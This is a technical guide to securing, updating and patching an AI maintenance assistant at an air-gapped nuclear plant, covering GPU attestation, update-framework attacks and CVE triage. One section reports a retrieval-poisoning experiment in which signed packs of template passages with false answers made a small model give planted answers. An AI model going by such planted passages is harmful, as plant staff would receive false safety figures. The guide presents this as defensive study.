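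A publisher revokes a certificate when someone steals its key. Connected computers can check a certificate's status online, but plant staff have to carry in a revocation list, a signed file that names the cancelled certificates. Anjuna, which sells software for protected computing, documents two errors in its check of AMD processors, one for a missing list and one for a list that is too old. The company suggests supplying a current list or relaxing the age limit.

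The maximum list age the plant should accept depends on its delivery schedule. Suppose staff fetch a list on day 0 and load it on day 2, then fetch the next on day 30 and load it on day 32. Just before the second loading, the plant's list is 32 days old. This matters little for packages, because staff check them when a disc arrives and can put a new list on the same disc, but it does matter for servers that repeat a certificate check whenever they restart. A limit of 35 days would let these servers restart between deliveries, though they would miss any revocation in that time.

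All these checks depend on the clock. If it is a year slow, expired certificates and old revocation lists look current. A flat battery may reset it to a date before the certificates became valid, so that every check fails. Ordinary drift is much less harmful, since an error of 20 parts per million adds up to 1.7 seconds a day, or about ten minutes a year. The plant should run one internal time server, have two people set it against an independent clock, and raise an alarm if any machine differs from it by more than a minute.

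### Verifying GPUs offline

Hardware attestation lets a device prove what it is and what firmware it runs. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used once. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and measurements of its firmware and driver, signed with a key built into the device. The verifier checks the signature and whether the certificates have been revoked, then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's signed reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results, which also include whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions are off.

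An attestation check that runs on the plant's own computer can still need online services. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a workflow that compares the values locally but uses the company's online services for reference values and revocation status. Intel describes the same dependence in its own attestation service.

Reference values are easier to bring inside. NVIDIA tells air-gapped users to store them in advance. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows that NVIDIA's download service returns a hash and a last-updated date with each set, so staff can record these when they fetch the values in the staging area. Elsewhere, NVIDIA describes keeping the values outside the customer's systems as an advantage, because an intruder in those systems can't reach them. A plant that copies the values inside loses this separation. The signatures still prevent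 anyone from altering the values, but an intruder could replace them with an older set.

Checking whether a certificate has been revoked is harder. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* shows how to read reference values from a local disk, but its complete example still sends revocation queries to an NVIDIA address. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documents that a program can store the answers for a set time. But a stored answer can't contain the nonce from a new query, so it proves only that the certificate had not been revoked when NVIDIA replied.

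NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-site product that stores both kinds of data and is meant partly for air-gapped systems. Using it requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Before signing one, the plant should ask how new data would reach the product without a network connection.

For a new server, there is a simpler method that needs no such agreement. The command-line tool in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation software can save a GPU's report to a file and check it on another computer. The plant can use it before the server enters:

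1. Staff in the staging area generate a nonce and write it to a disc.
2. They start the new server from a temporary disk, with no network connection, and collect a report that contains the nonce.
3. They take the report back to the staging area and check it against NVIDIA's online services.

The server stays off the internet, and the revocation information is current. The report includes the GPU's identity and software versions, but a server that has never been inside the plant has no plant data to leak. Repeating this check from inside the air gap would mean sending a file out, so the plant should rely on stored data for routine checks.

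Passing attestation shows that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, which is how NVIDIA defines its purpose. It doesn't verify the weights, the container or the assistant's answers, and authentic firmware can have flaws. The plant also has to trust NVIDIA's account of what the measurements mean. Census Labs, a security company that tested these GPUs in cloud systems, found that attestation mostly worked as expected but that outsiders can't verify the firmware it depends on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a conference presentation on the security of the same technology, also concludes that the technology's proprietary parts hinder analysis.

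A failure does not prove tampering either. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 then report a mismatch. After a failure, staff should stop, look for a published explanation and test again with the recommended driver. If the certificate has been revoked, NVIDIA advises replacing the device.

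Attestation usually controls the release of a secret. For example, a supplier delivers an encrypted model, and the server receives the key only after it passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the check to fail before the key is released if the reference data is missing or out of date. The example plant's open-weight model has no key to withhold, so administrators have to add a rule to the start-up script that prevents the assistant from starting if the check fails.

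### Zero trust inside the perimeter

Many operators trust everything inside the perimeter once it has passed the entrance checks. Zero trust instead requires a check at each access, wherever the request comes from. *Implementing Zero Trust for Operational Technology at Nuclear Facilities* (Kim and Lawson-Jenkins, 2025), a report by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tells designers to assume that the environment is hostile inside the plant as well as outside, and that a breach has already happened. The report observes that operators tend to consider devices behind a data diode secure and may underestimate malicious insiders. Once someone has access to a security level, plants don't usually check again within it.

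Sandia's researchers are more doubtful that current systems can work this way. *Zero Trust Architectures in Nuclear Control Systems*, by Karch, Hahn and colleagues, describes three of the seven principles in the standard US definition of zero trust as "essentially impossible" today between industrial systems. These three require permission for each session, rules that respond to the current state of the user and device, and strict checks before every access. Control systems have to respond within fixed times, and the extra checks add delays and new points of failure.

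The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because Karch and colleagues' objection concerns machines that control equipment in real time. The maintenance assistant and the fault detector run on ordinary servers that don't control equipment, and a technician won't notice if a permission check adds a fifth of a second. The plant can therefore apply zero trust to its AI servers without applying it to the control systems. The detector should receive a copy of the sensor readings over a one-way link, so that a failed login on the AI side can't disturb the equipment.

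Zero trust still has a price in an isolated plant. It needs an internal service that issues identities and certificates, staff to read the logs, and more software that has to cross the gap. If the assistant and the login service each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, both work together for

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

of the time. Expected downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. Kim and Lawson-Jenkins recognise the danger that brittle controls lock out legitimate users and create safety hazards, and they added a principle that security must not interfere with safety functions. Technicians should accordingly be able to reach the approved procedures without the assistant or its login service.

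At this plant, the extra work is justified where it brings the most benefit. Administrators should log in again for each change, every service should have its own account, and servers should recheck hashes even when a file comes from the internal mirror. These measures would limit the damage from a malicious package that had passed every check at the entrance.

### The first installation

The checklist below assumes that the files have passed inspection and transfer. Each step needs a named owner, as in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. The template also calls for negative tests, in which staff present an altered image or expired reference data and confirm that the system rejects it. Without these tests, staff cannot tell a working check from one that accepts everything.

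| Step | Stop if |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the server's GPU, firmware and driver versions with the manufacturer's supported list | The combination is not on the list |
| 2. Collect a GPU report before the server enters and check it in the staging area | The check fails, or debugging is on, and NVIDIA has published no harmless explanation |
| 3. Rehearse the whole installation on a disconnected copy | A program fails to start, or a call to the outside remains unexplained |
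| 4. Bring in the server, wipe its disks and set its clock | It differs from the internal time server by more than a minute |
| 5. Install root certificates and revocation lists | A fingerprint differs from the paper copy, or a list is out of date |
| 6. Install the firmware, then the operating system and its packages, then the driver | A version differs from the rehearsal, or a new account, service or scheduled job has no explanation |
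| 7. Load the mirror and registry, then try to install a package with one altered byte | The altered package installs |
| 8. Load the assistant's container by digest | The signature fails, or the container needs privileged mode |
| 9. Install the detector's Python libraries from the mirror | Pip asks for anything outside the lock file, or a .pth file has no explanation |
| 10. Copy the weights and adapter, compare their hashes with the inspection record and make them read-only | A hash differs, or the service account can change a file |
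| 11. Start both systems and watch them for a day | Either one tries to reach the outside or write outside its own folders |
| 12. Remove the installers' administrator rights and have two people sign the record | A temporary account or password still works |

When a step fails, staff should find the cause on the rehearsal copy and then rebuild the server from the last step that passed, rather than work around the failure on the server. Firmware is an exception because an update may be impossible to reverse, which is why the version check comes first. Only someone outside the installation team should be able to waive a stop, and they should do so in writing. The plant ran without either system before, so it can wait another month for a correct disc.

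## Updating models, adapters and document collections

An update changes what the assistant does or knows, while a patch repairs a flaw in it, so they need different tests. Staff should investigate any change in the assistant's answers after a patch, because a patch should leave them as they were. An update has to change some answers, so staff must decide beforehand which changes they want and how much they will let other answers worsen. If one disc contains both, staff should install them separately so they can tell which one caused a change.

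### Weights, adapters and documents

The plant can replace the 70-billion-parameter model, replace the contractor's adapter, or change the documents the model consults. The table below partly follows a comparison by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, which they present as a judgement rather than a measurement.

| | New weights | New adapter | New documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 140 gigabytes | Usually tens or hundreds of megabytes | In proportion to the text, often a few megabytes |
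| Can a person review it? | No | No | The text, yes; the search index, no |
| What it can change | Any answer | Any answer | Answers for which the software retrieves the new text |
| How staff undo it | Reload the previous weights | Remove the adapter or reload the previous one | Withdraw the documents and their index entries |

LoRA, a common method of making adapters, shows why they are so small. The contractor leaves the model's own tables of weights alone and trains two thin tables for each one it wants to adjust. If W is a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, B could have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The serving stack multiplies B by A and uses

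W + BA

in place of W. W holds about 67 million numbers, while A and B together hold 262,144. An adapter that adjusts four such tables in each of 80 layers has about 84 million numbers and takes up 168 megabytes. That fits easily on a disc, but nobody can read 84 million numbers either.

An adapter is easy to remove as long as it stays in its own file. Some serving software can merge it into the base weights to answer faster, but staff then have to reload the original weights to undo the change. The plant should keep the adapter separate from the base weights.

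Documents are the safest component to update often. An engineer can read a new procedure before it is added to the collection, and the log can show which document version was used for an answer. But new documents only add knowledge and don't improve the model's skills. A new manual can give the assistant the right torque for a bolt, for example, but it won't make the model better at reading tables. Withdrawing a document also doesn't correct answers that technicians have already copied into work orders.

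Changing a setting can matter as much as changing a file. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis gave a small model five retrieved passages per question instead of three, its correct answers fell from 75 to 52 out of 100, although the model and the documents stayed the same. The plant should treat a change to the prompt or search settings as an update and test it the same way.

### Old, withheld and mixed releases

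Checking signatures does not prevent three attacks that use only genuine, correctly signed files. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a project on safe software updates, defines them.

In a rollback attack, an attacker gives a system older files than those it has already received. Suppose the contractor issues version 31 of the plant's document pack to correct a wrong pressure. An attacker who then delivers version 29 brings back the wrong pressure.

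In a freeze attack, an attacker withholds newer versions by repeatedly presenting the same files. The files are genuine, but the plant's staff never learn that a corrected version exists. An air-gapped plant is especially vulnerable because its staff are used to hearing nothing between deliveries.

In a mix-and-match attack, an attacker combines parts that the publisher never released together, such as the new base model with the previous adapter. Each part passes its own signature check.

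Comparing version numbers stops an attacker from installing a release older than the one a device is running, but not one that is newer yet still out of date. *RFC 9124*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, describes what signed firmware updates should contain and gives the example of a device that has been offline for a long time. If the device runs release 5 and the latest is release 9, an attacker can deliver release 7, which has a known flaw, and the device will accept it because 7 is higher than 5. Systems in an air-gapped plant are in the same position before every delivery.

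### How The Update Framework stops them

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification that grew out of research into flaws in Linux package managers. A publisher using TUF distributes signed lists alongside its files, and each list is assigned to a separate role with its own keys. The files can be of any type, including model weights.

| Role | What its signed list contains | What it mainly stops |
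|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Altered, substituted or endlessly long files |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets list | Mixing parts of different releases |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Withholding newer releases |

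Every list has a version number and an expiry date. The receiving software stores the last versions it accepted and rejects lower ones, which prevents rollback.

Suppose the publisher keeps separate targets lists for models, adapters and documents, as the framework allows. The plant last accepted snapshot 14, which names version 6 of the model list, version 9 of the adapter list and version 31 of the document list. The attacks then fail as follows:

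- **Rollback.** A disc arrives with snapshot 12. The software sees that 12 is lower than 14 and refuses it. It would also refuse a snapshot 15 in which one of the lists had gone back a version or disappeared.
- **Mixing.** The real snapshot 15 names version 7 of the model list and version 10 of the adapter list. If the disc has version 9 of the adapter list, the numbers don't match, and the software refuses the set.
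- **Withholding.** The disc repeats the files for snapshot 14. The software stops without an error, because finding nothing new is an ordinary result. It reports a possible freeze attack only once the timestamp list has expired.

The separate roles also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. Publishers usually keep the timestamp key on a connected computer that signs automatically, so it is the easiest to steal. A thief with only that key could keep vouching for the current snapshot but couldn't approve a new file. Other roles can require several signatures, such as two out of three.

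A thief who stole more of the publisher's keys could also sign a snapshot with a very high version number, and the receiving software would then treat every later genuine release as a rollback. To recover, the publisher issues a root list with new keys, and the software deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot. The software accepts root lists only one version at a time, and each must be signed with both the old keys and the new ones. A plant that has missed three root changes therefore needs all three lists on its next disc.

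In the example plant, the model's publisher and the adapter's contractor would each have their own repository. The framework doesn't combine trusted content from separate repositories, so neither snapshot would cover the pairing of model and adapter. The plant should therefore act as a publisher itself, with staff testing a complete set and then signing one release that lists the hashes of everything in it. They can do this even if the suppliers don't use the framework.

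Software that applies these rules can also have bugs. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a rollback flaw in go-tuf, an implementation of the framework. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 0.3.0.

### Expiry dates when deliveries are months apart

Expiry dates suit computers that check for updates every day. Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* gives an example configuration in which the timestamp list expires after 10 days. Suppose a plant receives a disc every 90 days, and each disc takes two days to get from the staging area to the internal network. A list signed on day 0 arrives on day 2 and expires on day 10, but its replacement doesn't arrive until day 92. Any program that rechecks the list will report a possible attack for 82 of every 90 days. If inspection takes nine days longer than planned, the list will expire before the disc arrives, and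 the software will reject the disc even though nothing is wrong with it.

Staff learn from false alarms like these to override the check or set the clock back. The signing system Sigstore distributes its trusted keys through the framework, so it has the same problem. Its client documentation, *package tuf*, warns that the caching options don't suit air-gapped sites and recommends supplying a file of trusted keys directly, which bypasses the framework. Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* instead tells users to carry in a fresh archive and checksum every time the lists change. Bypassing the framework ends the false alarms but removes the protection against withholding.

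Some developers would willingly give up regular re-signing. The Sigstore blog post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls it "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because the threat it addresses is narrow. That threat is less narrow for a plant where staff learn about new versions only from a disc.

A better arrangement is to check expiry twice. In the staging area, which has a connection and a reliable clock, staff check the publisher's dates on the day they download. The plant then signs its own release with an expiry date that fits its delivery schedule:

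validity = delivery interval + handling time + margin

With quarterly deliveries and a two-week margin, the validity period is 90 + 2 + 14 = 106 days. The example plant's monthly deliveries give 35 days, the same limit as for its revocation lists. A longer validity period lets somebody who intercepts the discs go unnoticed for longer, up to 106 days instead of 10, so staff should not add margin merely for convenience.

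The plant should also sign and deliver a release every month, even when nothing has changed, so that staff can treat a missing disc as a warning. To catch an old release being passed off as the latest, someone should telephone each supplier before a delivery and ask for its latest version number. Moran and colleagues suggest a similar check for devices without a trustworthy clock: show a person the expiry date and ask for confirmation, since people usually know what day it is.

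An expired release should raise an alarm and block new installations, but it shouldn't shut down an assistant that already works. Moran and colleagues add that the last release of a discontinued product should have no expiry date. Publishers often stop supporting open-weight models, so the plant may have to keep renewing its own signature on a model that nobody outside maintains.

Reading 140 gigabytes of files to check them can take over 20 minutes, and a list might expire in that time. The framework therefore records the time at the start of an update and compares every expiry date with it.

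### The Raspberry Pi experiment

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested how much extra checks add to a signature. They built a pack of 950 Wikipedia passages with a search index, signed it, and installed it on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with its software cut off from the network. They then gave the device nine bad packs and compared two ways of checking them. The basic method accepted a signature from any key on the device and compared the files' hashes. The layered method also checked a rising sequence number, an expiry date, a list of revoked keys, and whether the pack suited the installed embedding model.

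| Bad pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected | Expiry date |
| Built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Compatibility record |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | Revocation list |
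| Signed with a revoked key but labelled with the current one | Accepted | Rejected | Signature didn't fit the key on the label |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Signature |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected | Hash |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected | Hash |

The basic method accepted six of the nine, and the layered method rejected all nine. A valid pack took 4.53 milliseconds to check with the basic method and 4.55 with the layered one. Hashing the example plant's 140 gigabytes would take far longer, but the layered method's extra checks would still add almost no time because they only compare a few short values.

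The first version of the layered checker wrongly accepted the pack with the mislabelled key. It accepted a signature from any key on the device, but checked only the key named in the pack against the revocation list. The researchers found the mistake during review, corrected it and repeated the tests. A plant that writes or buys such a checker should test it with all nine bad packs.

The layered method depends on several assumptions that the researchers didn't test. One is that an attacker can't reset the stored sequence number. Staff could also reset it accidentally by restoring the server from an old backup, so the plant should write the latest accepted number in the custody record and check the stored number against it after every restoration.

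Preparing the search index took much longer than checking it, because the device needed 28.8 minutes to turn the passages into numbers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that publishers should build the index and isolated devices should only verify it. That makes sense for a Raspberry Pi, but the example plant has much faster servers and can build the index inside the facility from text its engineers have read. It then doesn't need to accept a prebuilt index, which is the one part of a pack that nobody can review.

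### A signed pack with false contents

The researchers' poisoned pack was newer than the installed one, compatible and correctly signed, and it passed every check. To make it, they chose 30 questions that a 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and gave a wrong answer. They then added these 150 passages to the original 950.

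The search returned poisoned passages for all 30 questions, filling an average of 2.9 of the 3 available places. Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave another answer once.

Checks on the answers did hardly any better. One check withheld an answer if the similarity between the question and the best passage was below 0.50. Genuine answerable questions scored 0.60 on average, but the poisoned passages scored 0.80 because they repeated the question's wording. Two other checks tested whether the answer appeared in the retrieved text and whether the text supported it. They stopped only one of the 14 planted answers, because the poisoned text supported those answers.

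The experiment used one device, one family of small models and an English question set. The paper is a preprint by employees of a company that sells software in this field, although they have released their code and data. The poisoned passages made up a large share of the collection and followed a template that a careful editor might notice. The researchers don't claim to know how few would be enough.

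The results on old and expired packs should hold on larger machines, because they follow from what each check compares. The figure of 14 out of 30 may not hold for a model with 70 billion parameters. A larger model might recognise a false statement about a well-known fact, but it has no independent knowledge of the test pressure for a particular valve at this plant. If the false passages displace the true one, the model has nothing to compare them with.

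The plant therefore must verify that documents are true before anyone signs them. The owner of each document should read every changed passage. Staff should also run a fixed list of safety questions through the old and new indexes and compare the passages they return. If a new passage displaces an established one, staff should find out why. This comparison would have exposed the poison on all 30 questions in the experiment, but it can't reveal an attack on a question not on the list.

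### Couplings that no installer checks

A non-malicious update can also cause harm by changing one part of the assistant but not a related part. Cesarano and Monperrus call dependencies between such parts "behavioural couplings".

**Adapter and base model.** The contractor trains BA to correct one W. Suppose a base weight is 0.50 and the adapter adds 0.10 to reach the value that works, 0.60. In the next release of the base model, the same weight is 0.62, but the adapter still adds 0.10, giving 0.72. If the tables in both releases have the same shape, the software applies the adapter without reporting an error, and millions of weights are slightly or badly wrong.

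**Index and embedding model.** The search compares the embedding model's numbers for a question, a, with those for a passage, b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no similarity. Suppose the old embedding model placed passages about pump seals at (1, 0), and the new one places questions about pump seals at (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so the search misses the passages the technician needs and returns other text. If the two models produce vectors of different lengths, the search fails with an error, which at least alerts staff to the mismatch. Similarity thresholds are also specific to one embedding model, so staff have to set them again when they change models.

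**Prompt and output format.** The prompt might ask the model to end each answer with the number of its source passage, which the display software then looks up. If a new model writes the passage's title instead, the software may show the answer without a source. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that the output format varied when they gave the same prompt to three models from one family. The smallest model returned only a citation, with no answer, for 30 per cent of questions, the middle one for 0.3 per cent and the largest for 4 per cent.

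In all three cases the assistant still replies quickly and fluently, so monitoring speed and error counts doesn't reveal the problem. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a team whose assistant gets worse over two weeks in which colleagues rebuilt the index, tightened a filter and edited the prompt. Without a record of which versions produced each answer, the team can't tell which change to reverse.

The April 2026 paper proposes a lock file for the whole system, which would name each part and state which other parts it works with, and a label on every response giving the versions that produced it. Mainstream serving software did neither at the time. The plant can manage a simple form of both by giving each tested set of parts a release number and logging that number with every answer.

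The plant holds its model weights on its own disks, so nobody outside can change them. Users of online models lack this protection. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months, with no way for users to return to the earlier version.

### Comparing old and new on local questions

Before switching, staff should run the old and new sets on the same questions and compare the answers. The questions should come from the plant's own work orders and manuals, and its engineers should approve the reference answers. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, to test whether the assistant reports that. The supplier shouldn't see the questions, and the people marking the answers shouldn't know which version produced them.

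Staff must choose the marking rule before testing, because a different rule can change the result. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis accepted any answer that contained the right phrase, their 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models both scored 75 per cent. Under a stricter rule that penalised extra words, the larger model scored 74 per cent and the smaller one 31 per cent.

They must also fix the tolerated change. Suppose the plant will accept a new model only if it is unlikely to be more than 3 percentage points less accurate than the old one. Staff ask both versions 400 questions:

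| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 320 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 28 | 32 |

The old version got 340 right (85 per cent) and the new one 348 (87 per cent). But another 400 questions would have given a somewhat different result, so the staff need the sampling error. Only the questions on which the versions disagree affect the difference. With b = 28 questions that only the new version got right, c = 20 that only the old one got right, and n = 400 in total:

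difference = (b − c) / n = 8 / 400 = 2 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √47.84 / 400 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to +5.4 points, about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The new version passes because the whole interval is above −3, so a loss of more than 3 points is unlikely. The interval includes zero, so the staff can't conclude that the new version is better.

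With 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −4.8 to +8.8 points, and the new version would fail the rule because there was too little evidence. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis had this problem with their tied models, which disagreed on 32 of 100 questions, with 16 in favor of each model. Their interval for the difference ran from −12 to +11 points, and they warned that the tie didn't show the models to be equally good.

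The calculation treats the questions as independent. If 50 of them come from one manual, a single formatting problem could spoil them all, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Staff should spread the questions over many documents.

An average can also hide a dangerous error. An engineer should read the new version's answers to all 20 questions that it got wrong and the old version got right. If any answer contains a wrong figure that could lead to an injury, the update should stop, whatever the average.

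If the new version answers 60 safety questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, because a model with that error rate would answer all 60 correctly about one time in 20. This is another reason for technicians to take safety figures from the approved procedure rather than from the model.

### Switching in stages and going back

A new version that passes should take over gradually:

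1. For two weeks, it answers copies of real questions in the background, and only the test team sees the results.
2. A few experienced technicians use it and report anything odd.
3. One department uses it for a month.
4. Everyone uses it, and the old set stays ready.

The durations are a matter of judgement and should be long enough to include unusual work. Two copies of the model at full precision need 280 gigabytes of graphics memory. If the plant doesn't have that much, staff can save a day's questions and run them through the new version overnight.

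Serving software can use a rule in its settings to split questions between model versions. Anyone who can edit that rule can switch the whole plant to another model without touching a model file. Two people should have to approve any change to the rule or to the acceptance test's questions and limits.

Rolling back an update requires the complete previous set of weights, adapter, embedding model, index, prompt, settings and serving stack. Keeping only the old weights isn't enough, because the new adapter isn't matched to them.

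Rollback protection also blocks a return to an earlier release, because the software rejects any release with a lower number. Staff shouldn't turn this check off. If release 7 turns out badly, they can sign the parts of release 6 again as release 8. The rule in *RFC 9124* is likewise meant to prevent a return to an old version without the consent of whoever has authority over updates. Before signing, staff should check whether the old software has a flaw that has since been fixed.

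Rolling back a model should not roll back the documents. If release 7 corrected a dangerous procedure, returning to release 6 in full would bring the dangerous version back. Release 8 should therefore combine the old model with the current documents. If release 7 also changed the embedding model, the current documents need an index built with the old embedding model. While both versions are in use, staff should add each new document to both indexes so that the old model can be restored with up-to-date procedures.

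## Patching libraries and removing compromised ones

When someone finds a flaw in a library or driver, the maintainers usually fix it and publish a notice. A connected computer can check for new notices every hour, but staff at the example plant learn of relevant flaws only if they collect the notices and compare them with the bill of materials. Because the patch is itself new code from outside, staff then have to decide whether the flaw matters behind the air gap.

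### Matching notices to the bill of materials

Most notices have a CVE number, which identifies one publicly known flaw, and list the versions it affects. Staff should download whole databases of notices to the staging area every day, since looking up packages one at a time would show an outsider what the plant runs. They should also download the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used, maintained by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

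The plant should check the notices twice. In the staging area, a program compares each day's notices with the bill of materials, so staff hear of a serious flaw without waiting for the monthly disc. That disc carries the notices inside, where a second program compares them with what is installed on the servers. The second check catches packages that are missing from the bill because somebody installed them without recording it, or forgot to remove them.

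Suppose the bill lists version 0.8.4 of vLLM, which serves the assistant's model, and a notice covers versions from 0.6.5 up to but not including 0.8.5. The program checking the bill against the notice reports a match. It has to compare version numbers part by part, because 0.10.2 is newer than 0.8.5 even though it comes first alphabetically.

AI software often doesn't fit this method. In *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a Tencent security laboratory, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that established databases largely lack entries for AI components. Many AI projects also number their versions irregularly. The serving program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, and other projects use development labels such as 2.3.dev or a movable "latest" tag. A program that expects ordinary version numbers may stop with an error or silently give the wrong result. For these components,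 the bill should include the exact source revision, so that staff can check whether it contains the fix.

The Tencent team's scanner labels its findings as verified, version-based or inferred. The plant could use the same labels for its own matches. A match would be verified if someone has confirmed that the vulnerable code is present, version-based if only the version number matches, and inferred if the notice gives no usable version. Version-based matches are sometimes wrong because Linux distributions often fix a flaw without moving to the version in the notice. A matching program can also miss a flaw in a library bundled inside another package.

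### Whether an attacker can reach the flaw

In June 2026 CISA issued a directive that tells US civilian agencies how quickly to fix flaws. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadline depends on four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
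- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control?

iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days* reports that flaws with the worst combination of factors must be fixed within three days, many others within two weeks, and the least serious within two months. Some can wait even longer. ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in CISA's first analysis of one agency, only 1 per cent of flaws needed the three-day fix, and most patches could wait for the next system upgrade.

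The example plant could use this scheme, but it has to change the first question. None of its internal servers is publicly exposed, so the original question would make nearly every flaw look less urgent. The plant should instead ask whether the vulnerable code receives anything an attacker could influence, including technicians' questions, documents, container images and every file on a disc.

The table applies this question to six serious flaws, using details from the software projects' own advisories. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors, and runc is the program that Docker and similar tools use to start containers.

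| Flaw | Possible effect | Affected versions | Fixed in | What an attacker would need at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32444, vLLM | Runs code on the server | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | 0.8.5, April 2025 | Network access to a server that uses an optional add-on called Mooncake |
| CVE-2025-23266, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | A container takes over its host | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8, July 2025 | A hostile container image that staff run |
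| CVE-2025-23280, NVIDIA's Linux driver | A program gains higher rights | 580 series before 580.95.05, and older series | 580.95.05, autumn 2025 | A hostile program already on the server |
| CVE-2025-52881, runc | A container takes over its host | Up to 1.2.7, and 1.3.0 to 1.3.2 | 1.2.8 and 1.3.3, November 2025 | A hostile image or container settings |
| CVE-2025-62164, vLLM | Crashes the server and might run code | 0.10.2 to 0.11.0 | 0.11.1, November 2025 | Permission to send requests directly to vLLM |
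| CVE-2026-22778, vLLM | Runs code on the server | 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 | 0.14.1, early 2026 | A model that accepts video |

The first flaw has a severity score of 10 out of 10, but an attacker can't reach it because the plant doesn't use Mooncake. The container toolkit flaw scores 9 but is more urgent for the plant because container images arrive on discs from outside. The driver flaw looks minor by itself, but it could help a malicious library that is already installed take over the whole server.

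The 2026 vLLM flaw lies partly in a video decoder bundled inside an image library, so searching a package list for the decoder's name could miss it. The assistant handles only text, so the plant can wait for the next routine patch. Staff should record that reason, because the flaw becomes urgent if someone later replaces the assistant's model with one that accepts video.

Staff should confirm each answer on the server itself, because an option they believe is off may be on. If they can't tell whether an attacker can reach a flaw, they should assume one can.

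### Testing, installing and recording a patch

Staff test each patch on the disconnected copy of the server that they used to rehearse the first installation. The IAEA advises making a security test system as similar as possible to the real one, because the details of an attack depend on the exact configuration. Patch tests also need a close match, because a new driver may work with one version of the serving software and fail with another.

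Staff check whether a patch has changed the assistant's answers by running a fixed set of questions before and after it, with random sampling turned off so that the model always picks the most likely next word. A new driver can still change how calculations round, which occasionally changes a word. An engineer should read every answer that differs and accept changes in wording but not in values such as pressures.

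Installing the fixed file does not always remove the flaw. A running program keeps the old library in memory until it restarts, and a container has its own copies of libraries, which patching the host doesn't change. For a flaw inside a container, staff have to bring in or build a new image, change the digest in the server's settings and delete the old image from the registry. They should then check which version is running.

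For each patch, the plant's record should give:

- the CVE number and the affected component
- the decision, the reason for it and who made it
- the old and new versions, with their hashes
- the date the notice appeared and the date the patch was running
- for a postponed patch, the temporary protection and a date for reviewing the decision

The two dates show how long each flaw stayed open. The IAEA lists patch deployment time among the indicators that managers can use to judge a security programme.

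If operators have to delay a patch, the guidance tells them to protect the system in some other way until they install it. At the example plant, staff might turn off the vulnerable feature, limit which machines can reach a port, or remove the package. The guidance adds that removing unneeded functions leaves fewer patches to assess.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Google's threat researchers estimate that the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that in October 2026 a cloud provider detected an attack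 on a flaw in the programming language PHP four days before the patch was released.

These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, a security company, puts the share at 0.8 per cent of flaws disclosed in 2025. A few attacks that began long before a patch can also pull the average below zero, even if most attacks came after the patch. Rapid7 reports that the median time for an exploited flaw to enter CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Attacks may begin well before CISA lists a flaw, so these figures probably overstate the time defenders have.

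The website Zero Day Clock gives an even shorter average of under 20 hours. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) repeats this number but refers readers to a critique of the data behind it, so the plant shouldn't base its plans on it.

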